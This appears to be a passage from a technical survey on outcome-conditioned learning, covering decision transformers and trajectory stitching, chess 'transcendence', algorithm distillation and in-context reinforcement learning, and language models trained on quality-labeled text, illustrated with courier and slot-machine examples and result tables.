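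Training a language model to act may also make it worse at predicting other people's writing. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, were worse than their base models at predicting arbitrary documents. The trained models also tended to repeat certain phrases across different answers to the same prompt, which Li and colleagues interpret as an implicit plan for the text. A model that follows such a plan has less need to account for everything a human writer might write next.

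## Whether these models can outperform their training data

"Outperforming the data" can mean four things. Suppose a courier firm's shifts average 36 on-time deliveries, its best driver averages 44, its best recorded shift has 48, and 55 would be possible with perfect driving.

| Claim | Courier example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Beating the average of the data | More than 36 | Favoring the better attempts |
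| Beating every demonstrator | More than 44 | Repeating the best attempts reliably, or canceling out individual mistakes |
| Beating the best recorded trajectory | More than 48 | Combining parts of different attempts |
| Reaching the optimum | 55 | Knowing the results of every action the best policy needs, and combining them correctly |

Exact conditioning on success never does worse than the recorded behavior, and in the example of the parcel crossing town it doubled the success rate. If outcomes don't depend on luck, conditioning can also beat every demonstrator, because a model that repeats the 48-parcel shift every day does better than a driver who managed it only once.

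Beating the best trajectory in the training data is harder. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* why the usual method can't do it in a deterministic task. The target return has to occur in the data, and it falls by each reward received. The model therefore earns exactly the initial target, which is the return of some recorded trajectory.

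### Stitching

Stitching gets past this limit by combining parts of different trajectories. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a three-state example to show that return conditioning can fail to stitch even with unlimited data. The states can be pictured as a depot, a harbor and a junction on courier routes. Drivers from the depot choose at random between two roads, one of which leads to the junction. Depot drivers who reach the junction always take the wrong exit, so no trip from the depot earns a reward. Drivers from the harbor also reach the junction, but always take the correct exit and earn a reward of 1.

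The best plan from the depot is to drive to the junction and take the right exit. The log contains both steps, but never in the same trip. Dynamic programming finds the plan easily, because the harbor trips show that the junction is worth 1, and the depot is one step away from it.

A return-conditioned model has no good target at the depot. Every recorded trip from there earned 0, so the formula is undefined for a target of 1, and a target of 0 makes the model choose a road at random, then take the wrong exit if it reaches the junction. Raising the target to 1 at the junction would fix the choice of exit but not the choice of road. A decision transformer might still take the wrong exit, because its input also shows that the trip began at the depot, and no recorded trip from there took the correct exit.

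Chen and colleagues reported that a transformer could stitch. They trained one on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. At each point, the model predicted the possible returns-to-go, and the program chose a target return by combining this prediction with a strong preference for short paths. The generated paths were nearly as short as possible, and 15.8% of them were new combinations of recorded segments.

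This result is consistent with the depot example. The program chose a new target at every point, which Chen and colleagues did not do in their other experiments. A random walker's next step also doesn't depend on where the walk began, so a larger set of walks could have included any path that joins two recorded segments. In the depot example, no amount of data from the same drivers would include the missing trip.

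### Stitching as generalization

In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers use "stitching" for three abilities. The first is finding a good path that the recorded policies rarely take, as in the random walks. The second is improving a policy several times in succession. The third is connecting a state to a goal when the two never occur in the same trajectory, which the depot example requires.

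Stitching can be treated as a form of generalization. In training, a goal-conditioned model sees each state only with goals that the same trajectory later reached. To stitch, it must handle a state from one trajectory with a goal from another. The usual guarantees for supervised learning cover new examples from the training distribution, but these pairs come from a different one.

The standard D4RL mazes were a poor test because most of the start–goal pairs used for testing already occurred together in the training data. Ghugare and colleagues therefore collected new data in which each policy stayed in its own region of a maze, then tested models on trips between regions. Both the decision transformer and the RvS network struggled. Ten times as much data barely helped the decision transformer, and extra layers made no difference.

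Their remedy changes the goals in the training data:

1. Group all recorded states into clusters of nearby states.
2. Take a training example with state s, action a and goal g.
3. Pick a state w from the same cluster as g, usually from another trajectory.
4. Replace g with a state that came after w in w's trajectory, and train the model to predict a as before.

Suppose one courier drove from the depot to the market and another drove from the market to the harbor. The first courier's turn out of the depot can then serve as an example of how to reach the harbor. Training on such examples improved both the *RvS* network and the decision transformer on five of six maze tasks. With camera images, it improved the *RvS* network on all four tasks and the decision transformer on three. In one of these tasks, which used returns, each recorded policy collected one of two keys, and the model had to collect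 both to earn a return of 2, which never appeared in the training data.

The method needs a reliable measure of distance. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close in a straight line but far apart along the path around it, and swapping one for the other would teach the model the wrong action.

### When the best trajectories are too rare

Even if a good trajectory can occur in the data, it may be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example in which the first choice leads to one of two places. In the better place, the right action earns 1 point per step, but the behavior policy takes it only 10% of the time. In the worse place, the right action earns half a point, and the behavior policy takes it 50% of the time. After a wrong action, no more points are available.

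A return of 5 requires five right actions in a row in the better place, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. In the worse place it requires ten right actions in a row, but the probability is about 1 in 1,000. A model conditioned on a return of 5 will therefore almost always choose the worse place. It is also more likely to choose the worse place for every other positive return that both places can produce, though the difference is smaller when the return is small.

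In a task of H steps, only returns above about H/2 are impossible in the worse place. Getting one such return takes around 10^(H/2) attempts, or ten billion for a 20-step task. Dynamic programming needs only examples of each action in each state, because it can calculate the value of repeating the right action without an example of a long run of them.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this problem with a point moving in a plane. The data were 100 random walks that drifted toward the top right, while the goal was in the center. They scored the same kind of data in three ways:

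- With the "ring of fire" reward, each step in the goal earned 1 and each step in a ring around it cost 1. The ring was larger than the goal, so most walks that reached the goal lost more than they earned. The return-conditioned models never achieved positive returns.
- With a reward only in the goal, they still had difficulty, but a positive return at least showed that a walk had found the goal.
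- With a reward that grew as the point approached the goal, they did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning.

Dynamic programming methods also did better on most of the standard benchmarks tested. The gap was largest in AntMaze, where the recorded behavior was very random and good performance required combining trajectories. On Pen, where a robot hand manipulates a pen, the decision transformer beat implicit Q-learning and TD3+BC, a value-based method with a cloning penalty, when there were only 25 human demonstrations, but the value-based methods caught up when given 5,000 expert attempts. Return conditioning therefore has an advantage when the data are good but scarce, since estimating values requires wider coverage of states and actions.

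Another test shows how a model can appear to stitch trajectories together. In the training data, all trajectories from the starting area went up, and a second group went from the left side to the goal. The *RvS* network did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the decision transformer failed completely. But when Brandfonbrener and colleagues added trajectories that went right from the starting area, the *RvS* network failed too. It had apparently been copying the most common first move, which happened to lead to an area where conditioning on the target return was useful.

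### Bringing values back

*Q-learning Decision Transformer*, by Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), uses a value function to correct the returns in the data. It first trains a value function V with CQL. It then works backward through each trajectory and replaces the return-to-go:

R_{t−1} = r_{t−1} + max(Rₜ, V(sₜ))

If the value function predicts a higher return than the recorded one, the method uses the prediction. CQL is designed to underestimate values, so a higher prediction is probably a real improvement. In the depot example, the junction has a value of 1, so a trip from the depot to the junction gets a return-to-go of 0 + max(0, 1) = 1. A target of 1 at the depot now selects the right road.

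The table shows scores in three mazes with a reward only at the goal, where 100 is expert performance.

| Maze | CQL | Decision transformer | With corrected returns | With corrected and discounted returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

CQL discounts later rewards, so its values were often too low to replace the undiscounted returns. Discounting the returns as well made the two comparable and brought the results close to or above CQL's.

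Yamagata and colleagues also tested whether each method could beat the best recorded trajectory. They removed the best trajectories from a Hopper dataset, taking out a larger share each time. CQL generally scored higher than the best remaining trajectory, while the plain decision transformer never did. The corrected decision transformer did so only after they had removed many of the best trajectories.

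Inaccurate values can also make the corrected returns worse than the originals. When rewards for the Walker robot arrived only at the end of each episode, CQL overestimated the values of many states in the medium-replay data, and the score fell from 51.6 to 29.6.

Correcting the returns doesn't remove the misleading history, which still shows that a trip began at the depot. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) addresses this by varying how much of the history the model uses. At each step, the model estimates the best return it could achieve with each history length and uses the length with the highest estimate. It keeps the history when the current attempt has gone well and drops it when the attempt has gone badly, so that it can continue as if it had arrived by a better route. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) describes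 the resulting stitching ability as limited.

Liu and colleagues instead set the target at every step to the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state, a method they call *reinforced return-conditioned supervised learning*. In the depot example, the target is 0 at the depot and 1 at the junction. A model given only the current state then succeeds half the time, whereas it always fails with the usual target. They prove that in deterministic tasks, with exact predictions, the resulting policy is at least as good as any policy with a consistent target from the data.

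To reach the best policy, Liu and colleagues also correct the recorded returns. They use the correction from *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, but replace V with the highest return-to-go recorded from the next state. Each pass through the data can carry a good result across another join between trajectories. In a deterministic task with H steps, H − 1 passes produce the best policy that uses only recorded actions. The depot example has two steps, so one pass is enough. Liu and colleagues distinguish this procedure from dynamic programming, but it works in much the same way, repeatedly passing the best known results backward.

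In large tasks, the same state rarely occurs twice, so a network has to estimate the highest return from similar states. It must estimate a percentile high enough to include rare successes. In a maze test where 10% of the trajectories led to the goal, the method stitched successfully when the network estimated the 95th percentile of returns but not the 85th. When only 1% led to the goal, the 99th percentile worked and the 90th did not. In a random environment, however, the highest returns may reflect luck, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad.

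The AntMaze results suggest that a learned value function still matters. The table compares the plain decision transformer, the same model with the new targets, a version that also trains with a value function, and QT, an earlier value-based variant.

| AntMaze data | Decision transformer | New targets | New targets and values | QT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 59.2 | 72.8 | 97.8 | 96.7 |
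| Small maze, diverse data | 53.0 | 63.2 | 84.6 | 96.7 |
| Medium maze, diverse data | 0.0 | 2.4 | 50.2 | 59.3 |

The new targets helped in the small maze but hardly at all in the medium one, where almost all the improvement came from the value function.

Even perfect stitching uses only recorded actions, and the best action may not be among them. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, using a single state where action a earns a reward of 1 − a². The best action is 0, but the data contained only actions more than 0.5 away from it. Better targets did not help the decision transformer find the missing actions, but adjusting its proposed action in the direction that raised a learned value estimate did. This worked because the reward was a smooth curve that a network could extend into the gap. In a harder task, the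 same adjustment could lead to an action whose value the network overestimates.

### Beating every player in the data

A model trained on demonstrators who make different mistakes can outperform any of them, even without a target return or a value function. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this in chess. They call it "transcendence" when a model performs better than every expert who produced its data.

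The effect depends on the sampling *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, a model samples moves from its predicted probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always chooses the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best expert if every expert contributes equally to every position. Its moves are then an even mixture of the experts' moves, so its average reward is the average of theirs.

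Sampling at low temperature acts like a majority vote among the players in the training data. Suppose three players each master a different third of all positions and, in the rest, choose at random among ten moves that include the best one. Each player finds the best move 40% of the time. In any position, the combined data give the best move a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 40% and every other move about 7%. Sampling from these probabilities finds the best move 40% of the time, while always taking the most probable move finds it every time.

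Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess. The models received only the written moves and results, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each model trained only on games by players below a certain rating, and the researchers then rated it using 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

| Highest player rating in the data | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
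|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No significant gain over 1500 |

For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated probability of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per position. But the gain was over five points in some positions, which suggests the lower temperature helped mainly by preventing occasional serious blunders.

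Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its training data. In common positions, the moves varied less than in the other two datasets. Players around 1500 may share more of their mistakes, and voting can't remove a mistake that most players make. But three datasets are too few to establish the cause. Since the other two models also stopped near 1500, the limit may partly reflect how much a network this small can learn without being given the board position.

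The chess model outperformed its training data by removing errors, and Zhang and colleagues write that this gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) identifies two other ways a model can outperform the sources of its data. It can draw on different specialists for different questions, provided they mostly write about what they know. It can also combine their knowledge to answer questions that none of them could, which requires varied data with examples of such combinations. The paper's framework does not cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

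### Better use of old data, or new data

Conditioning, stitching and voting all make better use of a fixed dataset. They can help a model find a good route that was already implicit in the log. If no driver has entered a particular tunnel, the model may correctly predict from similar tunnels whether it is open, but someone has to drive through it to confirm the prediction.

Methods that collect new attempts can get this information. Online upside-down reinforcement learning adds its best new attempts to its data, and RECAP, a robot-training method, got its large gains from practice on real tasks. After a few rounds, the policy may be far better than the original demonstrations but only slightly better than its latest data. A model can also use new experience without retraining if its input includes its earlier attempts.

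Some results for fixed datasets also depend on new experience, because researchers chose settings by testing trained models in the environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran each trained model for 100 attempts per setting and reported the best setting for each method. Yamagata and colleagues also assumed access to the environment for choosing settings, and noted that a proper offline method would have to do without it. A hospital or courier firm that can't run such tests may choose a worse setting and get a lower score from the same data.

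## Transformers trained on learning histories

A transformer trained on learning histories, such as courier logs that follow each driver from the first day on the job, learns to continue the improvement they show. In a new city, the model is given the log of its own shifts, so its driving can improve while its weights stay fixed. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers this ability to solve new tasks by using past actions and observations as input, which is called *in-context reinforcement learning*.

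### Algorithm distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced the best-known method:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learner on a task until it performs well, and save every observation, action and reward in order. Repeat this for many tasks.
2. Take stretches of these histories that cover several attempts, and train a transformer to predict each action from everything before it. The loss is the same as in behavior cloning.
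3. Freeze the weights and give the model a new task with an empty input. Add each observation, action and reward as it comes, and drop the oldest steps when the input is full.

A learner drives slightly better on day 30 than on days 28 and 29. If the model has those two days as input and predicts day 30 accurately, it drives slightly better than the learner did in the input. That driving is then added to the input, which now resembles the history of a more advanced learner, so the driving the model predicts next is better again.

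Transformers trained on learning histories learn to improve only if their input spans several attempts. The policy that produced the data hardly changes within one attempt, so a model that sees only part of an attempt can predict actions well by assuming that the policy stays the same. Earlier attempts may also contain information that the current one lacks. In the *Dark Room* task, the model searches a 9 × 9 grid for an invisible goal and returns to the center after 20 steps. Only the reward reveals the goal, so a model with no record of earlier attempts has to start its search again each time. When Laskin and colleagues varied the input length, improvement began to appear at about one attempt, and nearly optimal learning required two to four attempts.

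The other tasks included a larger grid, a grid with an invisible key and door, and *Watermaze*, where the model must find a hidden platform using camera images. The distilled model improved with practice on all of them. On the grids, it eventually matched RL², a method that trains a network by trial and error to adapt to new tasks, and on Watermaze it came within 13% of RL².

A model trained only on expert attempts failed to explore in most of the tasks. Experts go straight to the goal, so their records contain no searching or failure. An expert's first move, unlike a beginner's, also reveals where the goal is. If a model trained on these records happens to move left, it may therefore continue as if the goal were on the left, which is the same delusion that affected the slot-machine player.

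### An upward trend instead of a target return

These transformers learn to improve from the order of the records and aren't given a target return, so the user can't request an impossible return or a mediocre one.

Luck also affects these models differently from return-conditioned ones. In the earlier choice between a certain reward of 0.9 and a gamble that yields 1 a tenth of the time, a model conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles. A competent learner tries both actions, finds that the gamble usually yields nothing, and settles on the certain reward, and a model that imitates this learner will do the same.

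But the model also copies the learner's weaknesses. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) points out that many learners change their policies gradually, sometimes by design, and that models distilled from them are just as slow. The paper's remedy is to also train the model to predict the results of actions, so that it can plan instead of only imitating the learner.

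### Learning faster than the source

On new tasks, the distilled models needed much less experience than the learners they imitated, although those learners eventually performed slightly better. Laskin and colleagues attribute this efficiency to how they recorded the histories. The source learners ran many copies in parallel, 100 on the grids and 16 on Watermaze, and all the copies improved one shared policy. Each copy's record therefore shows a policy improving from the experience of all the copies, and a model trained on these records learns to improve as quickly from its own experience alone.

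Skipping attempts has a similar effect. Laskin and colleagues kept every tenth attempt from a source learner that ran only one copy, and the distilled model again learned faster than its source. Each attempt in the shortened record reflects ten more attempts of learning than the one before it.

These comparisons leave out the training experience, which came from 2,000 learning histories for the grids and 4,000 for Watermaze. Both shortcuts also omit information. If another copy found the goal, or the learner found it in a skipped attempt, the recorded learner heads there for no visible reason. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) report in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* that skipping too many attempts makes learning unstable, and this missing information could be one reason.

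### Predicting the best action

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* to predict the best action in a given state, instead of training it on learning histories. The model's input is the state and a set of interactions with the task, which can be random. For a courier, the input might be a particular junction and a record of somebody driving aimlessly around the town, and the correct answer would be the best turn at that junction.

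This training leads to behavior close to *posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The learner keeps a probability for each possible version of the task, draws one version at random according to those probabilities, and takes the action that is best in that version. It then updates the probabilities using the result.

Suppose machine A pays out 60% of the time, and machine B pays out either 90% or 30% of the time, with equal probability. B is better only if it is the 90% type, so the learner chooses B with a probability equal to the current probability that B is the 90% type. A win on B triples the odds that it is the 90% type, and a loss divides them by seven.

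| Pull | Machine | Result | Probability of choosing B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 50% |
| 1 | B | Loss | 12.5% |
| 2 | A | Win | 12.5% |
| 3 | B | Win | 30% |
| 4 | B | Win | 56% |
| 5 | B | Win | 79% |

After the first loss, B's expected payout is 37.5%. A learner that always chose the machine with the higher expected payout would never try B again, even if B were the 90% type. A learner using posterior sampling would still try B one time in eight.

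A Decision-Pretrained Transformer can learn these probabilities without calculating them explicitly. B is the better machine in 12.5% of the training tasks where it lost its only pull, so an accurate model gives B a probability of 12.5%. Sampling actions from the model's predictions is then posterior sampling.

Lee and colleagues prove this equivalence for a model that fits its training data perfectly, with a small change to the training method for tasks with several steps. The recorded actions must depend only on information in the record, not on hidden knowledge of the task. This condition rules out the delusion described above. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, the total shortfall from optimal play over K attempts grows no faster than roughly √K, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks as K increases.

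In tests with five slot machines, the model performed as well as Thompson sampling and other standard methods. In another test, a hidden pattern linked the machines' payouts. The training interactions came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the pattern, but the model learned to use it and did much better than that method. The best-action labels helped because they contained information that the interactions did not.

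On 20 new Dark Room goals, the model averaged a return of 61.5 when its input was a record of random actions with an average return of 1.1. Algorithm distillation did worse with random records because it learns to improve on its input, and the improved policy may still be far from the best one. A version of the model trained without perfect labels, using PPO agents for both the records and the labels, performed about as well and still beat algorithm distillation on the same data.

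Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained models match posterior sampling. One test changed the order of past results. In the example above, one loss and two wins on B should give B a probability of 56% in any order. Another test checked whether a model's probabilities stay the same on average when it continues from its own predicted results. Before the first pull of B, a win has a 60% probability and would raise B's probability to 75%, and a loss would lower it to 12.5%, so the average is still 50%.

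The original model and two variants failed every test of the first kind, and the variants, which also predict rewards, failed nearly all of the second kind. Some of these models still performed almost as well as Thompson sampling, so good performance isn't enough to establish that a model does posterior sampling. The failures don't imply that the models make poor decisions, because with 5,000 samples each, the tests can detect even small deviations.

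### Improvement or recognition?

A model that gets better with practice may have learned a general procedure for improving from rewards, or it may have learned a family of tasks and be using the rewards only to recognize which task it has been given. The second ability would help little with a new kind of task.

In *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, Sam Marks argues that the original experiments don't require a general procedure. Dark Room has only 81 possible goals, and the tasks are otherwise identical, so a model can simply go back to where the last reward came from, or wander if there hasn't been one. Marks would be much more convinced if a model trained on Dark Room learned a different kind of task from its input, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

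Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive a formula for a perfectly distilled model that seems to favor recognition:

P(action | history) = Σ P(task | history) × P(action | history, task), summed over tasks

The model acts as the source learner would, and the source learner doesn't know the task. If the history is complete, the learner's next action depends only on that history. The action probabilities are then the same for every task, so averaging over tasks gives the learner's own rule. Inferring the task matters when part of the history is missing, as it nearly always is in practice, because the model then has to infer what the learner had already found out.

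Several experiments help to separate the two explanations:

- **Reversed odds.** Laskin and colleagues trained a model on ten slot machines where the odd-numbered machines were the better ones in 95% of tasks, then tested it with the even-numbered ones better in 95%. The distilled model did almost as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it wasn't simply repeating the usual answer. But it had seen some tasks of the reversed kind in training.
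- **New combinations.** The grid with a key and a door has 6,561 possible tasks. Training covered fewer than 2,000, and the model was nearly optimal on mostly unseen ones. This rules out memorizing every task, but not a simple rule like the one Marks describes.
- **Meaningless labels.** *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) describes a test for language models that learn from examples instead of rewards. With random labels, a model can only recognize a familiar task. With abstract symbols as labels, it has to learn a new mapping. Performance with random labels didn't improve with larger models or more examples, while performance with abstract symbols did.
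- **More varied tasks.** Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024), in *XLand-100B*, recorded complete learning histories for nearly 30,000 tasks. Common in-context methods had difficulty generalizing to new and diverse tasks, which supports Marks's caution.

The variety of training tasks can change what a model learns. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers trained on few tasks behave like predictors that have memorized them, while those trained on many behave like predictors that generalize. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives two reasons. Memorization takes longer with more tasks, so the general solution has time to form. Beyond a further threshold, the network probably lacks the capacity to store all the tasks.

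Studies of the networks themselves show that transformers can implement a general learning procedure. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that training across many tasks can produce a network that does *temporal-difference learning*, which moves each state's value toward the next reward plus the next state's value. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, prove that a simplified transformer block can also improve a policy. In their experiments, transformers trained to imitate such updates developed the predicted structure and worked well on unseen tasks.

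The procedure a transformer learns can differ from textbook methods. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang, 2025) trained a transformer on navigation tasks inspired by rodent experiments. The model stored intermediate results alongside its memories and used them when choosing an action, a strategy that matches neither standard value learning nor standard planning.

### Longer histories, weaker data and changing tasks

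Doubling the length of a long input roughly quadruples the computation that attention needs. Beaussant and Mounsif therefore replaced the transformer with *Mamba*, a network that keeps a running summary and whose computation grows only in proportion to the input's length. On four simulated robot tasks with attempts of 50 to 200 steps, Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size. Its lead was small on two tasks and larger on the other two, and harder tasks seemed to need longer histories.

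Ma and colleagues kept the transformer but added a second one that repeatedly compresses older experience into a short summary. They tested the model on slot machines, interrupting the task with meaningless steps after 50 pulls. A plain transformer with an equally short input lost the information from earlier pulls and had to explore again. One with a longer input performed well when the interruption lasted 50 steps, the length used in training, but much worse when it lasted 100 or 200. The model with the summary matched the source algorithm at 100 and 200 steps.

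Many organizations have neither complete learning histories nor labels for the best action in every state. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained on mediocre records from many tasks by adapting advantage-weighted regression, which gives better actions more weight in training. A separate transformer estimates each action's advantage from the record. Without any best-action labels, the method performed about as well as a Decision-Pretrained Transformer in many tests. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) adds dynamic programming.

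Old experience can mislead a learner if the task changes. In the slot-machine example, if B wins ten times in a row, the probability that it is the 90% type rises to 99.998%. If B then became the 30% type, a learner that assumed a fixed task would need about 11 more pulls, on average, to return to even odds, and more after a longer winning streak. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, note that the usual tests on new but unchanging tasks don't measure this kind of recovery. They recommend changing the task partway through and measuring how quickly a model adapts.

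### Language models that improve from rewards in the prompt

Language models that were not trained specifically on the histories of reinforcement learners can also improve from rewards. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) found that models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters could learn classification tasks from rewards alone. However, the process was unstable, and the models had trouble learning from their mistakes.

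Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, extended this to open-ended tasks. After each attempt, they added the answer and its numerical reward to the prompt. They then told the model to try something different, to give the best answer it could based on earlier attempts, or to choose between the two.

One task was Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, produced the answers and scored its own steps from 0 to 3. The table shows the share of 100 problems solved.

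| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 6% |
| Reflexion, which adds written reflections on earlier attempts | 44% |
| Self-Refine, which adds written feedback | 47% |
| Best of many independent answers | 49% |
| Earlier answers with their rewards | 90% |

The 90% counts every problem the model solved at least once in 50 attempts. The method that chose among independent answers had a similar advantage, though, because a program picked the correct ones. Performance fell when Song and colleagues set all rewards to zero or kept only the last three attempts. Asking for different answers without giving rewards also worked much less well.

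Results on competition mathematics were more mixed. Qwen3-32B, an open model, improved from solving 9% of the problems on one competition to solving 33%. With its reasoning mode turned on, it improved from 52% to 60%, no more than with Reflexion. On another competition, Self-Refine did slightly better, with 83% against 80%.

The clearest evidence of learning comes from a test where the model had to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training ended. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the answer. Choosing the best of many answers and using Reflexion both soon stopped helping, but the model with rewards in its prompt kept improving over 200 attempts. It couldn't have recalled the abstracts from training, so the improvement must have come from the rewards.

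There are also signs of reinforcement learning inside language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) found temporal-difference signals in Llama 3 70B as it solved reinforcement learning problems from its input.

Such improvement normally lasts only as long as the record stays in the input. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes *Experience Distillation*, a way to make the improvement permanent by training the model to perform without the record as it did when the record was in its input.

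## Language models trained on text labeled by quality

Outcome conditioning also works on text, because a language model's training data mixes good and bad writing. A program scores each passage and puts a quality label in front of it, and the model trains on all the passages, good and bad. To get good text, the user starts the prompt with the label for good passages.

Conditioning on the good label targets the same distribution of text as deleting the bad passages from the training data, so any difference in the output comes from what the network learns from those passages. Luck matters less here than in games or driving, because a passage's score usually depends only on its words. But the method favors whatever the scoring program rates highly, including text it rates highly by mistake.

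### Markers for good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text (*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*). Developers usually let a model imitate all of its pretraining text and correct its behavior later. Korbak and colleagues instead put a "good" or "bad" marker before nearly every sentence or line of code, which worked much better than marking whole documents. When generating text, they started with the good marker and set the bad marker's probability to zero so that the model could not switch to it.

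The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid offensive language, avoid revealing personal information and follow the standard style guide for Python code. The table compares the paper's method, *conditional training*, with four alternatives. Capability here means how closely a model's predictions matched those of a much larger OpenAI model.

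| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Train on it under the bad marker | No other method did better on both behavior and capability in any task |
| Filtering | Delete documents with a low average score | Large improvements in behavior, but the largest loss of capability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Train the model to make its words less probable | Large improvement on offensive language, small ones on the other tasks |
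| Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression | Give it less weight in training | Small improvements and a significant loss of capability |

A classifier gave text from the model with ordinary training an average toxicity score of 0.0141, on a scale from 0 to 1, and text from the model with conditional training a score of 0.0011. The same classifier had labeled the training data, so these scores don't account for offensive text that the classifier fails to recognize.

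The effect of conditional training on capability depended on the task. The conditional model for the toxicity task was slightly better than an ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, it averaged 71.4, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary model. Conditionally trained models were worse than ordinary ones at writing working programs, and their text was somewhat less varied.

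Using the markers from the start worked better than adding them late. On the personal-information task, the average score for unwanted output was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues also tried correcting the model late in training using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left out the results because they were not competitive with supervised training.

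### Quark: labeling the model's own text

A fixed collection of text limits how good the best-labeled passages can be. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, had already used labels in a loop that adds the model's own text to the training data. The loop starts with a pretrained model, in this case GPT-2:

1. Give the model many prompts with the label for the best group, and score its continuations.
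2. Add them to a pool of earlier continuations, sort the pool by score and divide it into equal groups, each with its own label. Most experiments used five groups.
3. Train the model on all the groups with their labels, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.
4. Return to step 1.

The labels are relative, so "best fifth" means a higher standard as the pool improves. Upside-down reinforcement learning also raises the standard over time, by requesting higher returns.

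Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO, using the same automatic toxicity score as the reward for both. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic result in 25 tries | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| The same for story-writing prompts, absent from training | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
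| Perplexity on the first set of prompts | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |

Quark did better than PPO on all three measures, without the value function that PPO uses. But human raters saw no overall difference in toxicity on the first set of prompts, judging each method's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons. They judged Quark's text more fluent in 28% of comparisons and PPO's more fluent in 18%.

Sampling from the improved model made toxic results much less common. When all the new text came from the original GPT-2 instead, 18.3% of validation prompts led to a toxic result, compared with 3.5% for the full method.

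SteerLM, a 2023 method from NVIDIA researchers, labels each answer with scores for several qualities, such as helpfulness and humor, and lets the user set each score separately.

### Feedback in words

A label can also be a written comment. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both earn a score of 0.8, although the comments describe very different answers. The researchers train a *feedback-conditional policy* to predict an answer from a question and the feedback the answer received. To use the model, they put favorable feedback before a new question.

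In the first stage, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B answered mathematics problems, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, commented on correct and incorrect answers. Qwen then trained on both kinds of answers. In the second stage, Qwen generated new answers conditioned on favorable feedback, then trained on them with GPT-5-nano's new comments. If an answer conditioned on "correct and clear" was wrong, the training example paired it with the criticism it received, a form of hindsight relabeling that uses written feedback in place of goals.

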